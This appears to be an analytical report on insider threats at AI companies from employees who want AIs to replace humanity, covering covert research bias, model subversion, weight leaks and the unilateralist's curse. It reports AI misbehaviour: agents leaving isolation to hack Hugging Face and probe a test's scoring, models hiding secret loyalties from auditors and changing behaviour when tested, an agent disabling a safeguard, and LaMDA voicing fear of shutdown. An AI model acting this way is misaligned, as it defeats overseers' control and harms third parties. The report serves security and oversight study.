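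The successionist can reply that waiting is dangerous too, because people might destroy themselves first or establish permanent control over machines. If each year of waiting carried a one in a thousand chance of permanently losing a good successor, a ten-year wait would lower the chance of getting one by about one percentage point, which would cancel the gain from the research. So the case for haste depends on probabilities that nobody can measure, and someone acting in secret can't ask colleagues to check their guesses.

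The worry that human control would harm AI minds deserves serious attention. If some systems can suffer, companies could cause suffering on an immense scale without noticing. That is a reason to investigate whether they can suffer and to treat AI systems better. But putting a model beyond its developer's control would not protect it, since anyone with a copy of its weights could run it as they pleased.

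One person also probably couldn't help in the way the argument requires. If AI succession is inevitable, as some of its supporters say, one engineer's secret help adds almost nothing. If it isn't, the main obstacle is probably that most people don't want it, and discovering a covert attempt would hardly change their minds. One person can also lower a company's standards much more easily than improve what it builds. An engineer can skip a check alone, but making a wise and happy mind, if anyone can do it, would take many people years of careful work.

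Acting alone on such a judgement is also risky when many people could do so. Suppose 100 employees each have a one per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful act would be good. If they judge independently and any of them can act alone, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will act. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. An employee who finds that no colleague agrees with them about a drastic step should therefore suspect that they are mistaken.

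Acting on the belief would also break the successionist's promise to their employer. Many moral traditions hold that it is seriously wrong to break one's word or to decide other people's fate without asking them. The successionist may think that only outcomes matter, but can't be certain of it, and so should give those wrongs some weight. Keeping promises has practical value for the successionist too, because people who can't trust one another's test results are unlikely to build a good successor.

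A determined successionist could answer that 10^100 outweighs any promise. But a colleague who believed that AI would destroy something of infinite value could use the same reasoning to justify secretly sabotaging the company's models, and the successionist would have no principled objection. Philosophers disagree about how to compare the stakes in different moral theories. If people always followed the theory with the largest number, they would end up obeying the most extravagant one.

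These objections may not stop someone who badly wants to act. The argument could serve as what Bélanger and colleagues call moral neutralisation, and to do so it only has to seem convincing at the time.

### Successionists who would want to go slowly

People who would accept only what Faggella calls a "worthy successor" have reasons to be patient. Some think AI systems should make the decisions, perhaps because designers could make them harder to corrupt than politicians, but they would first need good evidence that this was true. Others think AI minds should be the ones whose experiences make the universe worthwhile, and they would first need a much better understanding of consciousness than anyone has now. Some people who are open to an AI successor want humanity to think for a long time about what should come next and to stay willing to change its mind.

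The belief therefore does not by itself predict that someone will try to rush AI development. A successionist might even covertly delay a project if they thought the company was about to create an unworthy successor or mistreat a worthy one. Predicting which way a particular successionist would lean requires knowing what they think makes a successor worthy and how close they think current systems are to qualifying.

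### Relief from discomfort

People may also come to the succession view without reasoning their way to it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in October 2025 by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, explains in more detail how the view could relieve the tension of building something that might end badly. It starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Two beliefs that clash produce a similar error, which people experience as discomfort.

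Kulveit lists other sources of tension. People dread extinction, and it saddens them to think that machines will make human skill and achievement irrelevant. They have learned from a few centuries of experience that technology usually improves life, which is hard to reconcile with warnings that this technology could end it. The succession view relieves all of these tensions by treating the end of humanity as progress and the engineers who bring it about as heroes. Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people closest to the development of advanced AI.

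This explains belief better than it explains action. Someone who has made peace with their work can simply carry on, and has less need to do anything drastic. Any danger is probably more gradual. An employee who no longer minds the idea of human replacement might worry less about a failed safety test, then ignore one, and then need the belief more to justify having done so. This would fit the small steps that McCauley and Moskalenko describe, but nobody has documented such a sequence at an AI company.

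Kulveit largely sets aside individual choice to study how ideas spread, so his account can't identify which employees would adopt the view. It may also explain too much, since one could equally say that people fear AI because they enjoy knowing a terrible secret. Some successionists may never have felt the dread he describes, and others may have reached their position through years of thinking about ethics. Kulveit considers the view false and dangerous, so an explanation that doesn't depend on its being true will naturally appeal to him more than to a successionist.

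If he is right about even some of them, a good rebuttal of the argument from future minds would not change their beliefs, because the discomfort would remain. Talking about what they intend to do might be more useful. McCauley describes British parole officers who stopped arguing with people convicted of terrorism offences about whether the West had made Muslims suffer. The officers accepted the grievance and asked whether violence was the best way to help. He thinks the approach is promising but gives no figures on how well it works. A manager could similarly avoid arguing with a successionist about their hopes for the future and insist only that they pursue them honestly.

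### Attachment to a particular system

An employee might act for the sake of one AI system, without holding any theory about the future. McCauley and Moskalenko list love for someone already in a militant group among the reasons people take radical action without radical ideas. Affection for a machine has already led one engineer to defy his employer.

In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, to see whether it would produce hate speech. Its replies included a statement that it was afraid of being turned off, and he became convinced that it was sentient. In April 2022 he shared his evidence with Google executives, who rejected his conclusion. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to congressional committee staff about what he considered unethical conduct at Google, and took his story to the Washington Post. He also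 published an edited transcript of his conversations with the model. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

Lemoine openly told his managers what he believed and made his case to the public under his own name. He wanted Google to seek LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, a much more modest goal than machine rule. But he put what he saw as the system's interests ahead of his employer's rules, and the model was far weaker than those companies sell today. Current systems hold much longer conversations, and some remember their users from one day to the next, so an employee now has more opportunity to become attached.

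Governments have started to treat such attachments as a security matter. In June 2026, American defence counter-intelligence officials published a bulletin on AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. A month earlier, a lawyer with 27 years' experience of security clearance cases wrote about reconsidering how such systems could affect clients, in ClearanceJobs' *The Security Clearance Risks of AI Companions and Chatbots* (2026). China went further and gave companies until 15 July to curb features that foster emotional dependence. According to FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), a policy brief that urges the United States to follow suit, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured their companion features in response.

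Officials are partly concerned about secrets. Scientific American cites a 2023 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that chatbot developers can store sensitive questions, which others might later hack or leak. FDD adds that companions can shape their users' beliefs. In both cases, the danger is that another person or a foreign state could exploit the relationship. An employee who wanted to help the companion itself would be a different problem. It matters most at AI companies, because few other employers give staff power over the system they have become fond of.

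Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich imagine an applicant for a high-level clearance who admits to being in love with an AI companion, and ask whether that makes the applicant a counter-intelligence threat. In another of their invented scenarios, a man reads that an engineer deleted his AI companion's database and turns up at the engineer's door. The man wants that particular companion back. An employee who felt the same way about an old model might try to stop the company from retiring or retraining it, and might resent the more capable model that replaced it, without caring whether machines eventually take over from humans.

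## Covertly redirecting research or building a model to act independently

A successionist insider could try to influence what an AI company works on, or to change a model so that it serves ends the company never approved. Influencing research mostly means making ordinary decisions in a biased way. Changing a model takes more skill and leaves behind an altered model that other people can examine.

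### Biased decisions about research

AI companies have more research ideas than they have computing power to test, so managers and senior researchers decide which projects get chips and staff, which worrying results to follow up and when to stop studying a question. A successionist in such a job could favour projects that make models more independent and give low priority to research on directing or stopping them. They could give a respectable reason for each decision, because some safety projects are badly designed and cancelling those is part of a manager's job.

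An honest manager might make the same decisions as an insider acting covertly, and some people would fall between the two. A researcher who is relaxed about AI replacing humanity may sincerely find a failed test less alarming than others do. That researcher isn't deliberately betraying anyone, and so isn't an insider in the narrow sense, but the effect on the company's work could be the same.

Examining many decisions together is of limited help in detecting bias. Suppose that honest managers approve half of all safety proposals and a biased manager approves 40 per cent. An auditor would need about 200 comparable decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few managers make that many, and the proposals vary in quality. Honest managers also differ from one another, so a manager with a low approval rate might just be more sceptical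 of safety proposals.

Even a public promise may not give the auditor a clear standard. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests. Some of them said it was never clear how OpenAI would spread the 20 per cent over the four years. If most of it could come in the final year, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI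 held back computing power for successionist reasons, and competition from other projects would be enough to explain the shortfall.

Outsiders still find this kind of allocation hard to check. In 2026 METR, a California nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic. It had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this check was dropped partway through.

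Test results and other safety evidence also leave room for judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". But METR agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence had since supported that conclusion.

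METR and Anthropic disagreed again about the next risk report, from August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk had been low but said the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The reviews describe honest disagreement, but if careful people with access to internal data can read the same evidence differently, an insider who preferred the reassuring reading would not stand out.

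One biased person could have only a limited effect this way. Colleagues can appeal a decision, and another team or a rival company may do the neglected research anyway. AI companies are also under strong commercial pressure to move quickly, so one more person pushing in that direction may change very little. A biased decision would matter most if it were hard to reverse and few people had reviewed it.

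### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide tampering with a model into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, and subversion, which gives it harmful behaviour so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. They describe three kinds of subversion, which the table compares with sabotage.

| Type of tampering | Effect on the model | How easily testers would notice |
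|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | It becomes less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run | Fairly easily, because its performance drops |
| Systematic bias | It slants its answers towards a political cause everywhere | Fairly easily, by asking it many questions about politics |
| Basic backdoor | It misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears | With difficulty, because the behaviour can stay dormant during tests |
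| Sophisticated secret loyalty | It uses its own judgement to advance someone's goals in many situations | With the greatest difficulty, because it may hide what it is doing |

Sabotage would be an odd choice for someone who wanted a powerful AI successor soon, though it might appeal to a successionist who thought the company was about to create an unworthy one. Systematic bias would be easy to notice if, for example, the model argued for machine rule whenever a user asked about politics. A secret loyalty fits a successionist's aims most closely. It is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve interests its developer has not approved.

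Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders "moderately likely" to attempt an attack of this general kind. They consider nation-states the most likely attackers, and rate terrorist organisations as likely as insiders to make an attempt but less likely than a state to succeed. Their category of insiders includes foreign recruits and people with personal grievances as well as those who act from ideology, so the rating isn't specific to ideological insiders, let alone successionists. It is also a judgement about a new kind of attack, not a measured frequency.

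Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main attackers, because tampering with a model pays badly compared with stealing its weights or holding a company's data to ransom. Money was the most common main motive among the Americans in Herbig's study of espionage. If Banerjee and Aarne are right, money matters less in model tampering, and conviction may account for a larger share of whatever risk there is.

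The threat of prosecution should deter some insiders, but the law is not entirely clear. American economic espionage law plainly covers tampering that involves a foreign government. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether the main computer crime statute applies to an employee who subverts a model using access the employer provided. A successionist working without a foreign government would probably fall into this untested area.

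Banerjee and Aarne are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls. They also worry about junior engineers and researchers, who work directly with training data and model weights and whose actions attract less attention than an executive's.

### Whether a model could sustain a secret loyalty

When they wrote *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne thought models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf. They said models lacked the necessary intelligence, agency and situational awareness (an understanding of their own circumstances), but might acquire all three soon.

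Researchers have already built simpler versions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained openly available Qwen-2.5 models to favour a particular principal (the person or organisation a model secretly serves) under narrow conditions. Auditors who had a realistic amount of access and could only question the models couldn't tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. Nobody has yet established whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help its principal.

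Banerjee returned to the subject in May 2026, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. He argues that a secretly loyal model could cause a catastrophe only if it met three conditions:

- It understands its principal's goals and has learned the intended loyalty.
- It can hide that loyalty from its developer.
- It is capable enough, and has enough access, to advance those goals.

He thinks models already meet the first condition or nearly do. They would meet the third once they could automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. He is least sure about concealment, because a developer can read much of a model's written reasoning and restrict whom it communicates with, whereas nobody can read a human sleeper agent's thoughts.

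Evidence from later in 2026 makes concealment look easier. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. They also report that standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from some misaligned ones, including "Hacker-Opus", which researchers had deliberately trained to pursue goals their developer did not want.

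There is less evidence that models meet the third condition. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Some current models could probably hide a harmful disposition from standard tests, but nobody has publicly shown a model pursuing another person's goals for months, across many kinds of work, and passing them on to the next model. Banerjee and Aarne's judgement probably still holds for that most ambitious kind of loyalty, though models are closer to it than they were when the two wrote.

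### A model that answers to no one

Most research on secret loyalties assumes that the model serves a principal. The 2026 paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a hostile state and an AI company executive as examples. A successionist might instead want a model that pursues its own goals and takes instructions from nobody, including the successionist.

A model built to act independently would be harder to test for than one that serves a principal. To find the second kind, testers can list the likely principals, put the model in realistic situations where one of them would benefit, and see whether it favours that principal. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. For a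 model that answers to no one, testers would have to look for general signs, such as resisting correction, which a model can also develop by accident during training.

Some of the advantages that Banerjee sees for defenders would remain. If the person who made the change were removed from the industry, they couldn't try again, whereas accidental misalignment can come back in the next training run. One insider is also unlikely to have tampered with several companies' models, so those models could check one another's work. If the insider used AI agents to make the change, the instructions would exist in writing.

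The successionist would also be taking a bigger risk than someone who trained a model to obey them. A principal can give a loyal model new instructions if something goes wrong, but nobody could correct a model that had been successfully trained to take direction from no one. Training often has unexpected results. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers trained models on examples of insecure computer code, and the models then said that AIs should enslave humans. He also cites two papers in which trained loyalties did not spread to other behavior in this way, so the problem isn't inevitable. But a successionist who wanted a wise and curious successor might get a malicious one and be unable to stop it.

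A successionist who made a model disposed to resist control would have achieved only part of what they needed, because machine autonomy depends on what the model is able to do. The model would still run on the company's chips, and the company could retrain it or switch it off. It would become autonomous only if those measures stopped working, which depends on how much access the company gives it and how closely staff watch it.

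### Unauthorised changes at xAI and ByteDance

AI companies have reported unauthorised changes by their own staff in at least three well-known cases. No public evidence suggests a successionist motive in any of them.

Users of X discovered the February 2025 change to Grok because xAI lets users read the chatbot's system prompt, or standing instructions. One line was "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help. He also said that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out, that Musk was not involved, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The employee's account is not public, so it isn't possible to check whether the change was a misguided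 attempt to help or something a more senior person had wanted.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt early that morning to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add further checks and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Its statement did not name the person or give a motive.

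The third case happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Online posts claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese press reports attributed the interference to a workplace grievance over how the team shared its computing resources, and the intern reportedly denied responsibility.

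The ByteDance case is closer to sabotage than to subversion, because it disrupted a team's work and did not give a model a hidden purpose. In both xAI cases, someone changed written instructions, which any colleague could read and delete, rather than the model's weights. All three changes had effects that other people could see. A change to a model's weights might have no obvious effect for a long time, and nobody can tell its purpose by reading the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

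### One employee and many AI agents

AI agents now do much of the everyday work of AI research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues cite figures Anthropic published in September 2026, according to which about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time that August. Anthropic also said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result.

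Human safety reviewers see very little of what AI agents do at Anthropic. Other AI systems monitor the agents and flag about 100,000 records of their work each week, or one or two in every thousand. Staff examine about 50 of those. From these figures, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues calculate that the agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week, so a person reviews about one in every one to two million. The estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform and leaves out what employees read of their own agents' work, though that reading offers no protection against an employee who is misusing the agents.

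The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model estimate they are, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had already warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. But even if the true figure were three or four, one employee could do work that used to need a small team, and fewer colleagues would understand it.

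Agents could also make an insider easier to catch. People give them instructions in writing, whereas employers never had a complete record of what human colleagues said to one another at work. AI monitors can also read far more text than a security team could. But a monitor designed to detect agents disobeying their users may not flag an agent that does exactly what an authorised employee asks. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues also warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and found no published test of how well human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

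### Telling a person's act from a model's

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities.

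That August, METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

An investigator who knew only about the break-in might reasonably have suspected human hackers. Now that people know agents can do this, it is easier to make the opposite mistake and blame a model for something a person did. Suppose a company has 200 incidents of strange model behaviour, and an employee deliberately caused one of them. An investigator who always blamed the model would be right 99.5 per cent of the time but would never catch an insider.

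Harmful behaviour can also look deliberate when nobody planned it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If someone had trained the model to defer to Musk, its answers might have looked much the same.

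American intelligence researchers ran into a similar problem when they looked for trojans, or hidden backdoors, in AI models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own by learning false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these "natural" trojans much like planted ones, so finding a weakness doesn't prove that anyone put it there.

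An employee and a model could also share responsibility. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists outsiders, employees and misaligned AI systems as possible sources of the same tampering. An employee might ask an agent to speed up an experiment, and the agent might disable a safeguard to do it. The employee might have wanted that result or carelessly failed to consider it, and the same record of events could fit both explanations.

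In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) recommend that organisations using AI for high-stakes work treat the models as insider risks, because models, like staff, have authorised access that they could misuse. The analogy is useful for limiting access, because the same restrictions can apply to staff and software, but less useful for deciding who was responsible after something has gone wrong.

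Investigators can weigh whether the employee or the model was responsible by checking what the employee asked for and whether the model behaves the same way for other people. They also need reliable records of who changed the model and who approved the change. A company that wrongly blames the model may retrain it and leave the employee in place, while one that wrongly blames the employee may dismiss an innocent person and keep using a dangerous model.

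### Handing authority to AI openly

A company can also decide openly to give AI systems more authority. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, call this "Handoff". They divide it into handing over the work, the review and the decisions about what to do next. In their view, companies have nearly finished handing over the work and are quickly handing over the review. People still set the general direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

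Speed gives companies a strong reason to keep removing people from the process. Anthropic reports that sessions with Claude spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. If waiting takes up a share *f* of the total time, and everything else takes as long as before, removing the wait makes the work 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or five times as fast when *f* is 0.8. The benefit of removing people also grows as the rest of the process speeds up, because the wait then takes up a larger share of the time.

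Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues say that AI companies expect to develop new models with no human involvement between 2027 and 2028. This forecast comes from companies whose investors may welcome rapid progress. In November 2026, METR found that human researchers at Anthropic still controlled model development and used AI largely as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

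When a company openly hands authority to AI agents, managers can discuss the plan, regulators can ask about it, and the company can reverse it, at least while people still understand the work. But if the agents turned out to be misaligned, people could still lose control of AI development without anyone having acted secretly.

Open delegation also leaves a successionist with less to gain from secrecy. Someone who wants AI systems to take over research can argue for that at work, and many colleagues will agree for commercial reasons. Covert action would make more sense for someone who had lost that argument, or who wanted the agents to have powers the company had decided to keep for people.

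AI companies have not always made clear which decisions only people may authorise. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions as its agents take on more research, but Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note that it has not said which ones. They want companies to publish lists of such decisions, which might include starting a large training run or shutting down agents. Without a list, it may be hard to tell whether an employee who let an agent make one of these decisions broke a rule or followed normal practice.

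Requiring a person's approval may not be enough either. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents advising people had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. A manager could approve a decision without knowing that an agent had steered them towards it, or that a colleague had told the agent to do so.

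## Premature release and leaks

A company that discovers a biased decision or a tampered model can usually restart the neglected project or go back to an earlier copy of the model. But if someone publishes the model's weights, the company can't delete the copies on other people's computers, so an insider who wanted to put a model beyond its developer's control would need to succeed only once.

### How much a company can take back

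If a model that runs only on its developer's servers turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it quickly but can't undo what the model has already done, such as sending messages or deleting files. Published weights and ideas can't be withdrawn, and other people can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards.

An early launch on the company's own servers would help a successionist much less than a leak of the weights would. Even a leak would not make the model autonomous. It would still mostly do what the people running it asked, powerful models need expensive chips, and better models would soon replace it. Control would pass from one company to many people. But if one of them let the model act without supervision, its developer could not correct or stop it.

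### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of large language models, and offered access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. By early March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan had posted a file that let anyone download the model. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

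Meta did not deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. But 4chan users said they were already running LLaMA on their own machines, where a takedown request had no effect.

Vice identified the person who posted the file only as a 4chan member, and no public evidence suggests a successionist motive. The leak may not have involved a Meta employee, because Meta had given the model to people outside the company. An approved outside researcher would count as an insider under NPSA's broad definition, but checks on Meta's staff would not have covered them.

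The argument over openness continued after the leak. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that Meta would continue its open research, while most of the biggest developers kept their models closed. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Anyone who thinks publishing such weights is dangerous has as much reason to worry about the authorised release as about the leak. No catastrophe followed the leak, but LLaMA was far weaker than today's models, so this is poor evidence about what a leak would do now.

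### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

An insider can also give away what a company has learned about building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines how companies could protect "algorithmic insights", defined as new techniques and know-how that make AI systems work better or cost less. The report draws on previous research and on the judgements of 20 experts, gathered through a workshop and interviews.

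A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers and forbid staff to store them on laptops, but an insight may exist in code, design documents, slides, messages and the memories of everyone who has worked on it. Many engineers may need to know it to use it. It can also be very short. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, and they call the complete isolation of insights "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible".

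Stolen weights give the recipient a working model immediately. A leaked research insight can improve every model the recipient builds afterwards, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If a leaked idea halved it again, a rival that didn't already have the idea would therefore gain roughly eight months of average progress.

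A successionist might speed up AI development more by describing a training method to a rival laboratory than by leaking a finished model. The advantage could be brief, though, because other researchers often find the same idea independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some insights give their owners a lead of only weeks.

It may also be impossible to tell who leaked an idea, or whether anyone did. The experts worried most about leaks through people, including employees who accidentally reveal things in conversation or at conferences. If a rival started using a company's unpublished method, someone might have betrayed the company or talked carelessly, a former employee might have remembered the method, or the rival might have worked it out alone.

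### The unilateralist's curse

A leak is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, the danger that someone in a large group will act alone on a mistaken judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can take an action alone, and each estimates its value with random error. If they all act whenever their own estimate is positive, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the highest will usually be too high, and its error tends to grow with the size of the group.

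In one historical example from Bostrom and colleagues, staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. They believed that secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong, but its decision overrode those of all four governments.

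The mathematics is short. Let *p* be the chance that one person wrongly decides to take a harmful step, and let *n* be the number of people who could take it. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, they all refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one person acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In a hypothetical example, 200 people have access to a model's weights, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of deciding to publish them. The chance that everyone refrains is 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent, so there is about a 63 per cent chance of a leak even though the company can be 99.5 per cent sure of each person. Cutting access to 50 people would lower the chance of a leak to 22 per cent. Keeping all 200 but making each five times less likely to publish would lower it to 18 per cent.

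Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the size of people's errors. In one of their examples, the true value of the step is negative by one standard deviation of those errors. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and in a group of four there is about an even chance that someone will take it. The problem is milder if people can undo the step, though they still waste effort doing so and may not notice the harm in time. The reverse problem occurs when any member of a group can block a project, because the most pessimistic judgement then decides. A company that gave every employee a veto over releases would probably hold back good ones.

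To correct for the curse, people can share their information before anyone acts, or leave the decision to an institution or a vote, even if they still think the decision is mistaken. They can also adjust their own estimates by supposing that they are the most optimistic person in the group. In another of the paper's examples, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but members of a group of four should act only if their estimate is above one standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not an unavoidable flaw of groups, because rational people who share a goal would allow for it.

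A successionist may not share their colleagues' goal. Someone who wants AI to escape human control can attribute a colleague's refusal to publish to different values, and may therefore see no reason to revise their own estimate. The formula still applies, because it depends only on the probability that each person will act. But appeals to humility would probably have less effect on a successionist than on an employee who shares their colleagues' goal and has misjudged how to achieve it.

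*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on how people behave when they can act alone. The 1,518 participants included AI researchers, doctors, judges and elected policymakers. They generally took risky steps too often, giving too little weight to what other people might know. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A short access list might therefore both reduce the number of people who could leak and make each of them more cautious. The participants shared a goal, however, so the results may not hold for someone who would welcome an outcome the others fear.

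Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, seems to count against deferring to a group. Most people with his access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They add that a wider vote, including people without access to the documents, might have supported Ellsberg. A successionist could hardly rely on a wider vote, since most of the public presumably doesn't want an AI that nobody can stop.

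Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but thinks institutions often limit the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing despite signs of side effects, because later testing is meant to find them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and places future AI in all three categories. Publishing weights is a good example of this, because no later testing could prevent the harm.

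### What the independence assumption hides

The 63 per cent figure is calculated as if the 200 employees decided independently, but they read the same arguments, attend the same meetings and influence one another. If they always made the same decision, the chance of a leak would be only 0.5 per cent, the same as for one person. If exactly one of them was certain to leak and nobody knew which, the average chance per person would still be 0.5 per cent, but the company would be certain to lose the weights.

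A belief that spreads among colleagues gives a result between these extremes. Suppose the succession view has a one in ten chance of catching on at a company. If it does, each of the 200 has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, and if it doesn't, none of them will leak. The average chance per person is again 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent, because a leak is almost certain if the view catches on. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

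Shared opinions also make it harder to know how much a majority's disagreement should count. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90 per cent of people take their view from the same guru. Their agreement is not much better evidence than the guru's opinion alone. A would-be leaker could similarly object that their colleagues were repeating one memo from the safety team. But the leaker's own friends might be repeating one another, and someone eager to act is likely to notice the repetition only among the colleagues who disagree.

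### Leakers, launch teams and executives

A junior employee who leaks weights clearly breaks the company's rules whatever the motive, so investigators don't have to prove that the leaker believed in AI succession. Most personnel security targets people like this. Investigators may identify the leaker and still be unable to recover the model.

A team that presses for an early launch may do nothing wrong. Its members need approval from someone with the authority to give it, so the most optimistic of them can't decide alone. If they present their evidence honestly, a launch meeting also lets them share information, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But a team can ask again after a refusal. If reviewers had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model at each independent review, five reviews would give a 41 per cent chance of approval. Real reviewers remember why they refused,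 so the true figure would probably be lower. But unlike a refusal, publishing the weights can't be reversed.

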